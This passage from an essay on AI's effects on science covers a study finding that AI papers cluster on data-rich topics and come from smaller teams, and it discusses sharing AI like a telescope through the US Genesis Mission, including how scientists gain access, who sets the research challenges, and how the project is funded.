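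Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They measured the range of topics in a batch of papers by how much of that space the batch spanned. The typical span was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers were narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists' engagement with one another was also 22% lower in AI research.

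The availability of data explained much of this pattern, while the original importance of a topic and its funding explained little. AI papers cluster on topics that already have plenty of data to train on, so AI seems to be speeding up work in established areas more than opening new ones.

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI is good for individual scientists but narrows science as a whole. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. AI papers are concentrated on fewer topics than other papers, but science as a whole would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics to write them, rather than writing them in addition to their other work. Most of the data also predate research agents, which could make the effect either stronger or weaker.

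Telescopes have a similar bias, since they detect bright objects more easily than faint ones. Astronomers know this and correct for it when they count galaxies. Correcting for neglected topics is harder, partly because scientists may not notice the neglect, as Messeri and Crockett warn.

The study also bears on Kohli's claim that AI won't replace scientists. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The gap was smaller for established scientists, with 3.58 in teams that used AI and 4.01 in the others. This doesn't show that anyone lost a job, and junior scientists who used AI seemed somewhat more likely to go on to lead projects. But smaller teams offer fewer places for junior scientists to learn, and science will need people who know enough to check what AI produces.

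### Sharing AI like a telescope

No university could afford a large space telescope by itself, so astronomers share them. A committee of other scientists chooses the best proposals, and the data usually become public after a while. Google DeepMind argues that governments should make AI agents widely available to scientists, as they once had to do with supercomputers. Wide access would speed up research and let independent scientists find out where agents fail. Google sells AI, so it would benefit from this policy, but the point about independent testing is still a good one.

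The Genesis Mission is the US government's main attempt at this. President Trump launched it by order in November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy leads the project, which is connecting supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and experimental facilities in a single platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

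*The Genesis Mission Platform*, from the Department of Energy, calls the platform "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, predicts that it will be the most powerful scientific instrument ever. But the Department of Energy also describes the project's AI models as "active collaborators" that develop hypotheses and carry out experiments.

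The department's descriptions of automation are also inconsistent with the president's order. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website promises "AI for discovery, not automation", while the order calls for AI agents that will "automate research workflows". The platform as a whole could count as an instrument even if some of its parts are agents, just as an observatory could count as one even though people work there. But calling the whole platform an instrument makes it easy to overlook how much of the research those agents may direct.

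In some ways, scientists get access to Genesis as they would to a telescope. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that they submitted more than 5,000 proposals in the first year and that the project started 297, about one for every 17. Teams usually own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. Darío Gil, who directs the project, wants to make its tools available to all scientists and engineers in the United States. For now, the department promises access to only parts of the platform, and only for "qualified" researchers and companies.

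Genesis differs from most telescopes in who chooses the questions. Astronomers propose what to look at, and other astronomers judge the proposals. Under the White House order, the energy secretary draws up a list of at least 20 national challenges, in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and agencies use the platform to work on them. If AI already draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, a platform built around a government list could narrow their choices further, though a government may reasonably want research that serves national goals. The order also requires strict vetting of users and compliance with export controls, restrictions that seldom affect astronomers who want to use a telescope.

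Money is another constraint. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion to Genesis, in forms such as computing power and access to models. Congress had not yet approved the project's 2027 funding, and Gil said a lack of money was limiting its impact. He disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the project (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

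Many scientists can use the same model at once, so models are easier to share than observing time. But Nelson's worry about companies changing or withdrawing their models applies here too. A public platform would serve scientists better if it kept fixed versions of its models, so that others could repeat their work.

Sharing laboratory time may be even more important. Companies will probably keep selling access to agents whether or not governments help, but scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities where they test ideas. Google DeepMind suggests that public laboratories rent out bench space to researchers who want to check AI's predictions. Genesis has an advantage because the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories already have much of the equipment.
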